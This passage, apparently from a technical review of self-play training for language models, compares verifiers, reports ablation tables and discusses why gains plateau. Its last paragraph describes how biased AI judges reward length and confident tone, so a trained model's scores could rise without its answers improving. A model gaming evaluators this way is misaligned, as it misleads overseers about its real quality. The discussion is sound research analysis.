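Most of these methods produce their largest gains early. The word-guessing game added 1.5 points to LLaMA's average in its first epoch, 0.5 in the second and 0.4 in the third. Tool-R0's smaller models peaked at around the third round, although its 3B model was still improving after five. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern when training a model on its own labels. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third round, but further rounds either helped little or lowered the score. They suspect that errors in the labels had accumulated.

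These runs are much smaller than AlphaGo Zero's first run, which used 4.9 million games. SPIRAL used 400 steps of 128 samples, or at most 51,200 games, on eight H100 chips. In SPADE's game-based training, the solver played each of about 2,400 environments 64 times without the hint and 16 times with it. That is roughly 190,000 plays, a fifth of which were needed only to calculate regret. Each play takes far more computation than a move in Go because a language model must write out its reasoning over several turns. Some of the plateaus might disappear with larger models and longer runs, but Tool-R0's smaller models reached theirs well within the budget.

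### How much depends on the verifier

A verifier should matter most in long runs, where a wrong label can influence every later round. The collapses in training on majority votes and the stalling that Yu and colleagues describe both fit this expectation. But the verifier is not the only factor that determines whether self-play keeps improving a model. Every version of SPADE scored the solver by running code, yet the 30B model did not keep improving.

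| Version of SPADE | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| Full method | 58.3 |
| No documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| Fixed environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Untrained proposer and no memory | 40.5 |

The score reported for each trained version is its best on these same tests, which inflates all the trained versions' scores. Even so, the version with an untrained proposer and no memory scored almost 10 points below the untrained model. The other reduced versions peaked early and then declined, while the full method stayed strongest until late in the run because it had a better supply of suitable new tasks.

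Explorer-Zero's experiments allow a more direct comparison because they include an adapted version of R-Zero that counts the most common final state among the solver's attempts as correct.

| Method (% of tasks completed) | Source of the label | ScienceWorld | AppWorld, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | None | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| Proposer that does not explore | Most common final state | 4.8 | 29.5 |
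| R-Zero | Most common final state | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Explorer-Zero without subtasks | State the proposer reached | 24.7 | 45.8 |
| Explorer-Zero | State the proposer reached, with subtasks | 42.9 | 59.7 |

R-Zero relied on a vote but did as well as Explorer-Zero without subtasks, which checked states. R-Zero differed far more from the other method that used a vote. The large improvement came with subtasks, which change both the tasks and the solver's reward. These results weaken the claim that a verifier is decisive, at least over a few hundred training steps. Tool-R0 also weakens it, since it matched curated data without any independent check that its labels were right.

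Verifiers differ in how much they guarantee, so a model can train on a wrong label even when a program has checked the result. In Absolute Zero, the question is what a program does, so running the program gives the right answer by definition. In SPADE, the model writes the scoring code, which can run without errors but reward something other than what the task describes. In Explorer-Zero, the saved state proves that the proposer reached that state, but the written task may still describe it badly.

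The results suggest that a verifier limits how far errors can spread, and that the proposer's tasks determine whether the model has anything left to learn. Without a verifier, self-play can improve a model for a few rounds if its answers are usually right. Nobody has yet shown a model improving for long this way, but the runs without a verifier have been short and have mostly used small models.

Creative writing and scientific hypotheses have no program to check them, so self-play there needs a judge. Yu and colleagues gave nine language models 150 pairs of responses in which length, formatting or a confident tone could mislead a judge. Without guidance, the models preferred the better response 36 to 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Written criteria raised this to between 64 and 84%. A model trained on the unguided judges' preferences would probably learn to write longer, more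 confident answers, and its scores would rise whether or not the answers improved.
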